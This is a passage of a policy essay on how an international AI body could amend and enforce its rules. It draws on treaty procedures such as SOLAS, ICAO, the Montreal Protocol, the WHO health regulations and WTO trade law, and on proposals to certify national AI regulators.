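Under these rules, an amendment can come into force 18 months after adoption. Governments came close to that speed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, adopting a security code for ships and ports in December 2002 and bringing it into force in July 2004. Less urgent changes take longer. One set of amendments adopted in May 2004 came into force in July 2006. The UK Government's *Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) records that the committee set an acceptance date of 1 July 2019 for another set, adopted in May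 2016.

Governments have seldom objected, and the treaty discourages them from doing so, because other governments may refuse to recognise an objector's ship certificates on the matters that the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, during which the others must still recognise its certificates. An AI body could also treat delay more leniently than refusal, since many governments would share the aims of a new testing rule but have no laboratory ready to carry out the tests.

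SOLAS's treatment of existing ships would be harder to copy. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, changes to its structural rules apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect, which spares owners from rebuilding hulls. With AI, the danger may come from systems already in use, and restricting or updating them usually costs developers far less than structural changes cost shipowners.

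### The Montreal Protocol: a majority that binds everyone

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 2, its parties can tighten or speed up cuts in any chemical the treaty already controls, a step known as an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided this includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notification. A government that objects can only leave the whole treaty, on a year's notice, which would expose it to the treaty's trade restrictions.

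The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In June 1990 the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustment took effect in March 1991. The parties also added new chemicals to the treaty in June 1990, but that amendment required ratification, so it came into force only in August 1992 and only for the countries that had ratified it.

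The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus, and none has withdrawn. The power to vote may still have mattered, because a lone objector knew that the others could outvote it. Its effect is hard to tell, since companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, which made tighter limits much easier to accept.

### The International Health Regulations: each state may refuse

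The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on detecting, reporting and containing disease outbreaks. A simple majority of the World Health Assembly can amend them, though members normally seek consensus. An amendment then binds every state that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline, no matter how many other states reject it.

For years governments hardly used this power. After a full revision in 2005, they made only one small change before the COVID-19 pandemic, concerning yellow fever certificates. In May 2022 they agreed to speed up future amendments by cutting the time for rejecting them from 18 months to 10, and the time before they take effect from 24 months to 12. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change. New Zealand's newly elected government, which had promised to test the amendments against the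 national interest, did so days after taking office. The opt-out let it reconsider its predecessor's support for the change before the change became law.

In June 2024 the Assembly adopted much broader amendments, which created an alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and an arrangement to coordinate funding for poorer countries. The United States rejected them in July 2025, a day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. objected that they would give the WHO too much influence over domestic health policy. The WHO replied that it had no power to order lockdowns or similar measures and would gain none. The US government had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had not rejected them. Italy also rejected them. They took effect for most other states in September 2025, while the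 older version of the rules continued to apply to the United States.

If some members refuse a change, members can therefore end up with different rules on the same subject, including different procedures for changing the rules. For example, states that had rejected the faster timetable had eight more months to decide on the 2024 amendments.

### A testing rule that 29 of 193 states oppose

Suppose that an AI body has 193 members, as ICAO does, and proposes a rule that developers must test advanced systems in a set way before release. The governments of 164 members support it and 29 oppose it. If everyone entitled to vote does so, the five procedures give these results:

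| Procedure | Needed to adopt the rule | Needed to stop it afterwards | What the 29 can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objections | Does not arise | Block it, as any one of them could |
| ICAO | 24 of 36 Council members | 97 states disapproving | Declare that their own rules differ |
| SOLAS | 129 votes | 65 states objecting, or half of world tonnage | Exempt themselves, and risk losing recognition of their certificates |
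| Montreal Protocol | 129 votes, with a majority in each group of countries | No procedure | Comply or leave |
| International Health Regulations | 97 votes | No procedure | Reject the rule for themselves |

The 29 governments make up 15% of the membership. To defeat the rule under the SOLAS headcount, they would need to persuade 36 more governments to object.

Attendance can change the outcome in the SOLAS committee, which may vote with only one-third of governments present. If all 29 opponents attended but no more than 86 governments voted, the opponents would have over a third of the votes and could block adoption. At ICAO, they could block adoption if 13 of them sat on the Council, because the other 23 members would be one vote short. Under the Montreal procedure, the outcome would depend largely on how the body grouped its members. If the ten states with the most important AI developers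 formed one group, five opponents in that group could deny a proposal the majority it needed there, even if all the other 183 states supported it.

An exemption protects the 29 states it covers but may do little for the other 164. If states can opt out without losing anything, they will again be tempted, as in the two-country example, to skip testing while others pay for it. An exempt state must therefore give up some benefit, as a shipping nation does when its certificates are no longer recognised.

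### Counting computing power instead of states

The SOLAS tonnage test prevents governments with few ships from imposing rules that most of the world's fleet would ignore. For the same reason, an AI body could weight objections by each member's share of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, as of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are rough.

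With a threshold of half, the United States could block any rule alone, while China could not block one even with the support of every country except the United States, because together they would have only 25%. Lowering the threshold to one-third would not change either result. China would get a veto of its own only if the threshold were 15% or less. In the testing example, the 29 opponents could block the rule only if they included the United States. With a threshold of half, the United States would lose its veto only if its actual share were more than a third below the estimate.

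A weighted veto would let the United States block a testing rule for every member, whereas an exemption would still let the other 192 members apply the rule to each other. The veto might seem only to recognize American power, because no testing rule would achieve much without the country where most of the computing takes place. But China would be unlikely to join on those terms, and its absence would weaken the body almost as much as an American refusal to join.

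Governments would also have to decide which country each data centre's computing power counts towards. SOLAS counts a ship towards the country where it is registered, wherever its owner lives, so Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for more than 40% of world tonnage. If an AI body counted data centres by location, one that an American company built in the Gulf would add to the host country's voting weight, whereas counting by ownership would add that weight to the United States. Under either method, voting weight would not reflect how many people a dangerous system could harm.

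### Speed and consent

Fast amendment can let governments make political choices without parliamentary approval by treating them as technical details. Under the ozone treaty, for example, a parliament that ratified a 50% cut in CFCs in 1988 saw its country committed to a complete ban two years later, with no second ratification. The security code of 2002 went further by widening a treaty's scope, as governments used a treaty about safety at sea to impose new duties on ports.

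Defenders of these procedures reply that parliaments consented to them when they ratified the treaties. This argument is stronger when the treaty limits what the procedure can change. For CFCs, Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol specified which chemicals the adjustment procedure covered and what the parties could change, and adding a chemical still required ratification. The argument is less convincing for port security rules, which few legislators could have expected when they approved a ship safety treaty in the 1970s.

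Legislators also need time to react. A SOLAS amendment leaves at least a year for objections, which is long enough for a parliamentary debate if ministers inform parliament promptly, but ten working days before a Council vote is too short. A country could protect its parliament by legally requiring the government to object to every amendment until legislators approved it. But if 65 members of the 193-state body did this, their automatic objections would defeat every amendment, and the body would again have to wait for ratifications. Governments can also bypass legislatures when they reject amendments. Two cabinet secretaries announced the US rejection of the health amendments, and Congress did not vote on it.

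For an AI body, the most promising compromise is to divide the rules as the Montreal Protocol does. Officials could update test methods and reporting forms quickly, while any new power or new category of regulated system would need ratification. Computing thresholds are harder to classify, because a technical change such as lowering one from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP could bring universities and small companies under rules written for a few very large companies. The treaty might therefore allow officials to lower the threshold at most tenfold without returning to parliaments. If the computing needed for a given capability really falls threefold a year, officials keeping pace would use up that allowance in just over two years, a fraction of the time that ICAO's members took to ratify a larger Council. A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically each year by a fixed formula. Parliaments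 would then approve the whole schedule in advance, but would rely on a forecast of technical progress that might prove wrong within months.

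## How could a body enforce its rules, even on states that stay out?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that wants to skip safety testing has good reason to stay out. Its developers would save the cost of the tests and could charge less than competitors in member states. But member states control their own markets, and the most detailed proposal for enforcing AI rules relies on that control.

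### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies that a country's regulatory system meets agreed standards, and other countries restrict trade with those that lack a certificate. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how this could work for AI. Two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft, whose products the standards would cover. The paper's proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would leave out military and intelligence systems, partly because the authors expect arms control to take much longer.

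The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators and companies, then audit whether each country had put them into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. It would certify countries rather than individual companies. A careful developer in a country with a weak regulator would therefore lose access along with the careless ones, which would give it a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

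Members would then enforce the standards through their own laws. They would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. They could also refuse other products made with the help of AI, such as a car that engineers designed using a model trained in an uncertified country. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. A certificate would not guarantee access to these exports, since governments restrict chips for other reasons too.

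In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade bans into its own law to get a certificate. Treaty enforcement usually faces the same dilemma as safety testing, because the government that punishes a violator bears the burden while every member shares the benefit. Here, a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk its own certificate, so governments would have to organise to stop enforcement rather than to start it. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a major market left, others might follow.

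A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, but governments may agree to such penalties mainly where they already want the treaty to work.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the regime by agreeing on the first standards, then use their trade policies to bring in other states.

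### What the national regulator would still decide

The IAIO could leave each country to choose its own way of meeting the standards. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country would have to license:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing
- data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips, which would report their chip purchases and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

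The MIRI draft agreement also sets a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would generally make crossing it illegal. Under the IAIO proposal, a developer would need permission from its own government. The national regulator would decide who got a licence, inspect the company and punish violations, and it could impose stricter rules than the IAIO required.

A government would lose the freedom to leave frontier developers unlicensed, or to pass a strict law and then ignore it. Governments that prefer light regulation would therefore lose the most autonomy. A country that already licensed its developers might have to change very little.

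Many countries could not staff a capable AI regulator. If they asked, the IAIO could monitor companies for them, while their own governments kept the power to impose penalties. This would be cheaper than building a national agency, and foreign buyers might trust it more. But a poor country's alternatives would be an agency it could not afford or exclusion from members' markets, so the request might not feel very voluntary.

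### When it pays to comply

Suppose a developer would have to spend 10 to meet the standards, and would lose its sales in participating markets if it didn't. If those sales are worth 25, complying leaves it 15 better off. If they are worth only 5, complying leaves it 5 worse off, so it defies the rules and gives up the sales.

This treats all revenue as profit. If the developer keeps only 30% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, losing sales of 25 costs it 7.5, and it would rather lose them than spend 10. In general, it complies when

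revenue in participating markets × profit margin > cost of compliance.

At a 30% margin, sales in the participating markets would have to exceed 33. A business with thin margins is therefore harder to discipline than one with the same sales and wider margins.

Each new member strengthens the incentive to comply. In the simpler case, where revenue is all profit and the participating markets are worth 5, the developer has 13 at stake once a country worth another 8 joins, so it complies. Departures can reverse this. If the participating markets are worth 25 and a member worth 18 leaves, only 7 remains and the developer stops complying. The departure of one large market could therefore bring down the whole arrangement.

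A developer that gives its models away, or sells only at home, has no foreign sales to lose, but chip controls might still put pressure on it. If foreign sales are worth 5 and access to imported chips is worth 8, the total of 13 again exceeds the cost. However, export controls do not remove chips already in the country, and running an advanced model takes far less computing than creating one, so someone who has copied a finished model may need few chips to misuse it.

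The same pressure works much better on a small exporter than on a country with a large home market. Suppose that compliance costs an industry a third of its sales, because the rules apply to what it sells at home as well as abroad. Two countries each sell 25 to participating markets:

| | Small exporter | Country with a large home market |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 30 | 300 |
| Sales in participating markets | 25 | 25 |
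| Cost of compliance | 10 | 100 |
| Gain or loss from complying | +15 | −75 |

The small exporter complies because 83% of its sales depend on access to the participating markets, while compliance costs one-third of its sales. The large country stays out because it depends on those markets for only 8% of its sales. The contrast would shrink if testing cost the same for each model regardless of how widely it sold, since a large developer could spread that cost over more customers. Both industries would comply if it cost each of them 10.

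A large state can also retaliate against the members' exports, and its products may be hard to replace. If the United States failed an audit, Australia would have to block American AI systems that its own businesses use. If a government doubted that its voters would tolerate this, it might never carry out the threat, and the US government would know that.

A paper from the Washington International Trade Association (WITA, 2022) gives Vietnam as an example of the pressure on a smaller exporter. Vietnam wanted lower duties on its footwear and clothing, so it made significant domestic reforms to join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that included the United States. The United States left the agreement in 2017, before it took effect. A government that changes its laws in return for market access may lose that access after the laws have changed.

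### How aviation does it

Aviation is the closest existing model. ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme examines national regulators, and ICAO publishes how well each state complies. According to ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*, the programme monitors states continuously through an online system, audits them, and checks whether they have corrected the weaknesses it found. It assesses states on eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft, so the consequences depend on how other states use the results.

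States that meet ICAO's minimum standards benefit because other members must recognise their aircraft certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them at least match those standards. China's civil aviation law repeats this condition, and the EU has a similar rule. The duty limits the autonomy of the country receiving the flight, which cannot reject a foreign pilot's licence just because its own examination is harder. Many countries nevertheless add their own safety requirements for foreign aircraft.

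An AI regime would need a similar duty for its certificates to be worth having. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) explains that certification appeals to companies because it eases entry to foreign markets and spares them overlapping requirements. The article is about certifying AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to countries. If every member tested imports again, a government would pay for a strict regulator and its developers would still face all the foreign tests. The International Electrotechnical Commission prevents this in its product certification system by forbidding participating countries to repeat each other's tests. Members of an AI body might find such a rule hard to accept, because one regulator's mistake would let a dangerous system into all of their markets.

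The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplements ICAO's audits with its own assessments of other countries' regulators. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor’s Checklist Specific Operating Regulations* (2025) covers one of the critical elements in 35 pages, and has specialists in law, operations, airworthiness and licensing review the regulations separately. Under the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), a Category 1 rating means a country meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight.

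A country that fails the FAA's assessment goes into Category 2. Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can then prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The usual penalty is milder. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, airlines already flying there may continue at their existing level but cannot add services, and airlines new to the US market cannot start. The same restrictions apply to code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights. An AI regime could copy this approach by letting existing products stay on sale while blocking new ones. That would avoid disrupting current users, but it would do little if a dangerous product was already on sale.

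In 2020, the FAA lowered Pakistan's safety rating after revelations that hundreds of commercial pilots had received fake licences. airfreight.news' *U.S. FAA Faults Pakistan’s Civil Aviation Safety Standards* reports that this blocked every Pakistani airline from adding flights to the United States. The US Transportation Department had separately halted all flights by Pakistan International Airlines, and the EU had taken similar action. Penalising the whole country made sense because its licensing system was partly at fault, but the downgrade also restricted any airline whose pilots had earned their licences. Because the downgrade came after the scandal, the case does not show that a routine audit would have caught the fraud.

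Europe also penalises individual companies. After three fatal crashes in 2005, the European Parliament voted that October to create a blacklist of unsafe airlines and ban them from operating in Europe. By 2009 the list was in its ninth revision, according to AeroSafety World's *Making a List* (2009). A blacklist of AI developers would be fairer to careful companies in badly regulated countries, but it would require examining each foreign company from abroad, which certifying whole countries is meant to avoid.

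Many states fail aviation safety assessments because they lack money or staff, and the FAA often finds that they have too few experienced airworthiness inspectors. Countries that fell short on AI would probably lack experts too. Other ICAO members sometimes help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train its officials, and together they resolved a serious safety concern. An AI body that penalized states without offering such help would mainly be punishing them for being poor.

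Trager and colleagues point out that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting all improved over those 75 years, so the figures cannot show how much of the gain in safety came from ICAO, let alone from the threat of exclusion.

Aircraft are also much easier to exclude than software. Officials can see a foreign airliner and refuse it permission to land, but an AI service can arrive through the internet, and officials can rarely tell from a product which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues compare this with certified timber, which looks the same as any other wood, so auditors follow it from forest to shop. Digital files can be marked, but a company could use an uncertified model to write code and not mention it. An import ban would therefore work best against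 well-known companies with offices, contracts and paying customers in member countries.

### Money-laundering lists and ozone trade

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies more on banks than on border controls to put pressure on countries. It evaluates whether a country has adopted its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and separately whether the country's system achieves 11 outcomes in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey" list while they fix them, and the worst cases go on a "black" list. Foreign banks and investors can then treat dealings with the country as riskier, demand more checks or take their money elsewhere. This can happen even to a country that doesn't belong to FATF and had no vote on its standards.

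The lists appear to help change national law. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also warn that money laundering is hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much it has fallen. An AI body could similarly find it fairly easy to count the countries with a licensing law, but hard to show that the laws had prevented accidents or misuse.

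Banks are a powerful channel for enforcement because almost every economy needs foreign payments. No equivalent exists for AI products today, and a country can still do without most foreign customers for its AI. The closest equivalent may be the supply of advanced chips, which only a few countries can cut off. If one of those countries stayed outside the regime, the members could not effectively threaten to cut off the supply.

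The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out therefore could not expect to become a haven for producers supplying everyone else, and companies in member countries had less reason to fear losing business to it. This also helped in domestic politics. Trager and colleagues note that US industry supported the treaty probably in part because it wanted competitors abroad to face the same rules. AI developers facing strict national rules might support international ones for the same reason.

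Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but the trade restrictions were only one reason. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals became available, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The chemicals were also easier to control than AI. A customs laboratory can identify a CFC in a cylinder, and the same CFC does the same damage wherever it comes from. No such test can show whether the regulator responsible for a piece of software did its job.

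### Sending inspectors instead

The IAEA checks more directly, by sending inspectors to nuclear sites to compare what they find with what the government has declared. If they discover a violation, the agency can refer it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Trager and colleagues consider this too political and too slow for AI. The IAIO would instead leave inspection to national regulators and penalties to the importing countries.

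An AI inspectorate could check three kinds of thing:

- **Chips.** They are physical objects, and a chip in one data centre cannot be in another. A registry could give each chip an identity number and record its owner, and inspectors could compare the registry with the records of manufacturers and buyers.
- **Data centres.** Inspectors could check a building's size, its chips and the connections between them, and ask the operator who uses them.
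- **Training runs.** A regulator could try to confirm that a developer ran the declared project on the declared hardware. Testing the finished model's abilities would require further access, sometimes to its internal workings.

Finding large data centres is the easiest part, but inspectors could still miss some. Outside researchers, such as Pilz and colleagues, have counted only a small part of the world's AI supercomputers. Inspectors with a legal right to company records should do much better, but a government would keep a secret project out of those records. A developer could also split a training run among several data centres, each below the reporting threshold.

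Finding out what a known set of chips is doing is even harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2024 that some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. The 2025 MIRI draft relies heavily on human inspectors and intelligence instead. No government has tested a full system of this kind against a rival determined to cheat, so claims that verification would work are still largely predictions.

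More thorough inspections would reveal more of a developer's code, data and training methods, which are among its most valuable property. Trager and colleagues imagine an improvement that makes training ten times more efficient. An inspector who learned of it could pass it to a competitor without taking any files. States are already believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

Military secrets are even harder to protect. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspectors can count stored explosives without weakening them, but a cyber weapon depends on its target not knowing about it. If an AI system had found a flaw in a rival's network, an inspector who saw the flaw could warn the rival to repair it. A data centre may run military and commercial work on the same chips, so a government might refuse inspectors entry even if it was complying with the agreement.

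Great powers have not accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA carries out in states without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate that exempted them in the same way would miss most of the world's advanced AI, because most of it is in the United States and China. This is a strong argument for jurisdictional certification, which would keep international staff out of the leading companies and let each government guard its developers' secrets.

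The drawback is that everyone must trust national regulators. A government might go easy on a company it saw as a national champion, and an auditor who looked only at the regulator's laws, staff and procedures could miss it. Trager and colleagues expect some states to respond by assessing foreign regulators themselves, as the FAA does. A state might even demand to monitor foreign companies directly as a condition of trade. This could restore confidence, but it would bring back much of the intrusion that certification was supposed to avoid and make the IAIO's own certificate less valuable.

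Secrecy would also affect the standards. Someone setting a sensible FLOP threshold needs to know how efficient the best training methods have become, and the companies that know may not want to say. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from member states, which only a few staff under confidentiality agreements could see. An AI body could do the same, or adopt a threshold that one government recommended without explaining why. The second option would reduce other members' autonomy, because they would have to change their laws for reasons they could not examine, on the word of a government whose companies compete with theirs.

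### Is it coercion?

A country outside the regime would have no vote on the regime's standards, yet its companies could lose their customers unless its parliament adopted those standards. *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US policy think tank, makes a similar complaint about California, which has 12% of the US population and 14% of the economy. It argues that companies elsewhere face a "coercive choice" between following California's rules everywhere and losing its market, so those rules become national ones without national consent. The complaint has more force between countries, because Congress can override California but no legislature stands above a group of countries that controls the largest AI markets.

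The usual reply is that every state may set terms for entry to its own market. Governments refuse unsafe toys and untested medicines, and foreign manufacturers have no vote on those rules either. They can still sell at home and in any other country that accepts their products. In 2015, after a passenger jet from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, the United Kingdom stopped all its flights to and from the Egyptian airport to protect its travellers, and it did not need Egypt's consent to do so.

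The reply is convincing when a state refuses an AI system because the system could harm the people who use it there. It is less convincing when the state withholds chips or refuses a car because of the AI model its designers used, since the car itself may be safe. Those measures are meant to change how another country governs itself, and only a danger that crosses borders can really justify them.

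Trager and colleagues would begin with threats to public safety, on which they think states largely agree, but they say the same system could also cover algorithmic bias and other harms. Once the trade bans existed, members might be tempted to use them in disputes over privacy, labour or speech. A treaty could prevent this by limiting certification to a short list of cross-border risks and requiring ratification of any additions. Trager and colleagues think WTO law would probably allow the trade bans.

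Small states would face this kind of pressure even without an international body. *International AI Institutions* describes an alternative in which powerful countries regulate on their own and use export controls or the size of their markets to extend their rules abroad. A small exporting state would have to satisfy whichever government it depended on, with no common standard to appeal to and no independent audit. An international body could improve that state's position if the state had a real say in it.

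Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers on the IAIO's board, but they also suggest reserving influence for the countries leading in AI, as the IAEA does with board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. They acknowledge that a small founding group could move faster but would have less legitimacy with other countries. Unless countries that joined later could renegotiate the first standards, they would get a vote only after the founders had set the rules that burden later members most.

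## When does a voluntary technical standard bind a government?

A country that joins no AI body may still have to take account of AI standards it never agreed to. The product rules of the WTO's 166 members come under its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), in force since 1995. A technical standard is voluntary, so any company may ignore it. But under the agreement, a government that makes a mandatory rule on the same subject must base it on the international standard or be ready to justify not doing so.

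### How the obligation arises

Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must use any relevant international standard as a basis for it, including one that is almost finished. It may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of pursuing a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem. The duty applies whether or not the body that wrote the standard intended it to. Governments accepted this duty when they joined the WTO, and it also covers standards written since then.

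A government can still decline to regulate. If it has no law on AI testing, it does not breach Article 2.4 by ignoring a standard on the subject. Complaints at the WTO usually begin with exporters, who object to strict rules far more often than to lax ones. International standards therefore tend to discourage stricter national rules, whereas the minimum standards that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would rule out laxer ones. A country subject to both would have less freedom to set its own rules than either suggests on its own.

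Whether or not an international standard exists, Article 2.2 prohibits technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of failing to achieve it. The article lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment as legitimate objectives, but others can qualify. WTO panels consider how much the rule restricts trade, how much it contributes to its objective and how grave the risk is. They then usually ask whether a less restrictive measure, reasonably available to the government, would contribute as much.

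Article 2.5 gives governments a reason to follow the standard closely. If a regulation pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 and is "in accordance with" relevant international standards, a panel must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the complainant proves otherwise. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains that this protection is narrower than it looks. When Australia defended its law on plain cigarette packaging, it relied on guidelines adopted under the WHO's tobacco treaty. The panel decided that the guidelines were not a standard, and that a government claiming the presumption must prove that it qualifies. Australia still kept its law because the complainants could not show that it was more restrictive than necessary.

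Two smaller provisions bear on AI thresholds. Article 2.8 requires governments to regulate performance rather than design where appropriate. A test of whether a model can break into a server fits this requirement better than a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the test measures what the model does and the limit describes how a developer made it. Under Article 2.3, a government may not keep a regulation if the circumstances that led to it no longer exist, or have changed so that a less restrictive rule would do. No matching provision requires a government to tighten a threshold that new training methods have made too lax.

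Central governments also answer for their states and provinces. A foreign complaint about an AI law in California would go to the US federal government, which must take whatever reasonable measures it can to make the state comply.

### Food safety and the hormone ban

Food safety has its own WTO treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which also covers animal and plant diseases. According to the text reproduced by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), members have the right to take such measures, but they need scientific evidence and a risk assessment. The SPS Agreement also names the organisations whose standards count. For food, that is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the WHO run jointly. The TBT Agreement names none, and da Fonseca Azevedo warns that governments can therefore choose whichever forum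 favours them.

Before 1995, governments could ignore a Codex standard at little legal risk, so losing a Codex vote did not matter much. The SPS Agreement increased that risk, and the first major dispute was over beef. The European Communities (EC), now the EU, had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones and applied the ban to imports from 1989. American and Canadian farmers used the hormones widely. In 1991 Codex members rejected standards that would have treated the hormones as safe. They voted again in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, and adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

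The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in *EC–Hormones*. Article 3.1 of the SPS Agreement requires members to base their measures on international standards, and Article 3.2 gives measures that "conform to" those standards a presumption of legality. The panel treated "based on" and "conform to" as equivalent, which would have turned every Codex standard into something close to binding law. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, reversed this in January 1998. It held that a measure conforms to a standard only if it adopts all of it, but can be based on a standard while adopting only some of its elements. The judges would not lightly assume that sovereign states had promised to obey recommendations. They also held that choosing a higher level of protection under Article 3.3 is a right in itself, so the complainant must first make a case against the measure.

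The EC still lost, because no adequate risk assessment supported the ban. Its studies examined the general cancer risk from hormones but barely covered residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert told the panel that beef from treated cattle might cause one case of breast cancer among every million women. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, but found this estimate insufficient because the expert had not studied the residues himself. A government defending an AI rule under a similar test could face the same problem. It might have good evidence that advanced models can write malicious code, but very little evidence of how much harm results from selling a particular kind of model.

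The EC kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and accepted retaliation. In 1999 WTO arbitrators let the United States suspend trade concessions worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada C$11.3 million. The United States put 100% duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. The American amount was about 30 cents a year for each EU resident, but the duties fell on producers who had nothing to do with beef. In a 2009 settlement, the EU opened a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef and the United States began to withdraw its duties. Hormone-treated beef is still not sold in the EU. The ruling left European governments to choose between lifting the ban and accepting retaliation that they could easily absorb.

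### Sardines and contested consensus

In *EC–Sardines*, an international standard changed European law. A 1989 regulation allowed sellers to call tinned fish "sardines" only if it was *Sardina pilchardus*, a species caught mainly around Europe. Peru exported a related Pacific species, which a Codex standard allowed sellers to call "sardines" with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained under the TBT Agreement that Europe had not used the standard.

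The EC replied that nobody had shown that Codex members adopted the standard by consensus. The Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that consensus was not required. An explanatory note in Annex 1 of the WTO's TBT Agreement states that standards from the international community are based on consensus, but that the agreement "covers also documents that are not based on consensus". A government that opposes a standard in committee may therefore still have to use it as a basis for its own law. This duty applied to the EC's regulation even though the regulation was older than the agreement.

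The panel had required the EC to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body instead required Peru to prove that the standard would achieve the EC's aims of protecting consumers and fair competition. Peru did so, partly because the evidence did not show that consumers across Europe understood "sardines" to mean only the European species. The EC's rule also contradicted the standard, so it failed under any reading of "as a basis for". In 2003 the EC changed its regulation to let Peruvian fish carry a qualified name. In a dispute over AI, neither side may have good evidence on whether a standard works, so the burden of proof could decide the case.

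### A closed club cannot write an international standard

An international body, as the TBT Agreement defines it, is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the TBT Committee, in which all members sit, filled this out with six principles for developing international standards. Locks (2023), in *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*, summarises them along these lines:

- Transparency: a standards body publishes its plans and drafts and leaves time for comments.
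- Openness: every member has the right to take part at all levels of the work.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedures seek consensus and favour no country, region or supplier.
- Effectiveness and relevance: standards meet regulatory and market needs, reflect science in different countries and do not harm competition.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.
- Development: the body helps developing countries to participate and takes account of their constraints.

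The principles looked like guidance until *US–Tuna II*. In the eastern Pacific, some boats catch tuna by chasing the dolphins that swim above them and surrounding both with nets. American law denied a "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way. Mexico's fleet followed a regional agreement that allowed the label if an observer saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured. Mexico argued that this definition was an international standard the United States should have used.

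In 2012 the Appellate Body used the committee's principles to interpret the TBT Agreement and rejected Mexico's argument. States could join the regional agreement only if its parties agreed by consensus to invite them. The Appellate Body would have accepted this if interested states were invited automatically, but Mexico could not prove that they were. The United States therefore had no duty to use the definition.

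The United States lost a World Trade Organization dispute with Mexico over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels because its rules discriminated, failing to properly address dolphin deaths outside the eastern tropical Pacific. Mexico won the right in 2017 to retaliate by about $163 million a year, and the Appellate Body approved a revised American rule in December 2018. Although shops could sell tuna without the label, the judges treated the scheme as a mandatory technical regulation because nobody could make a dolphin-safe claim without meeting its conditions. A government that created a voluntary "safety-tested" label for AI and banned all other claims about safety testing might get the same treatment.

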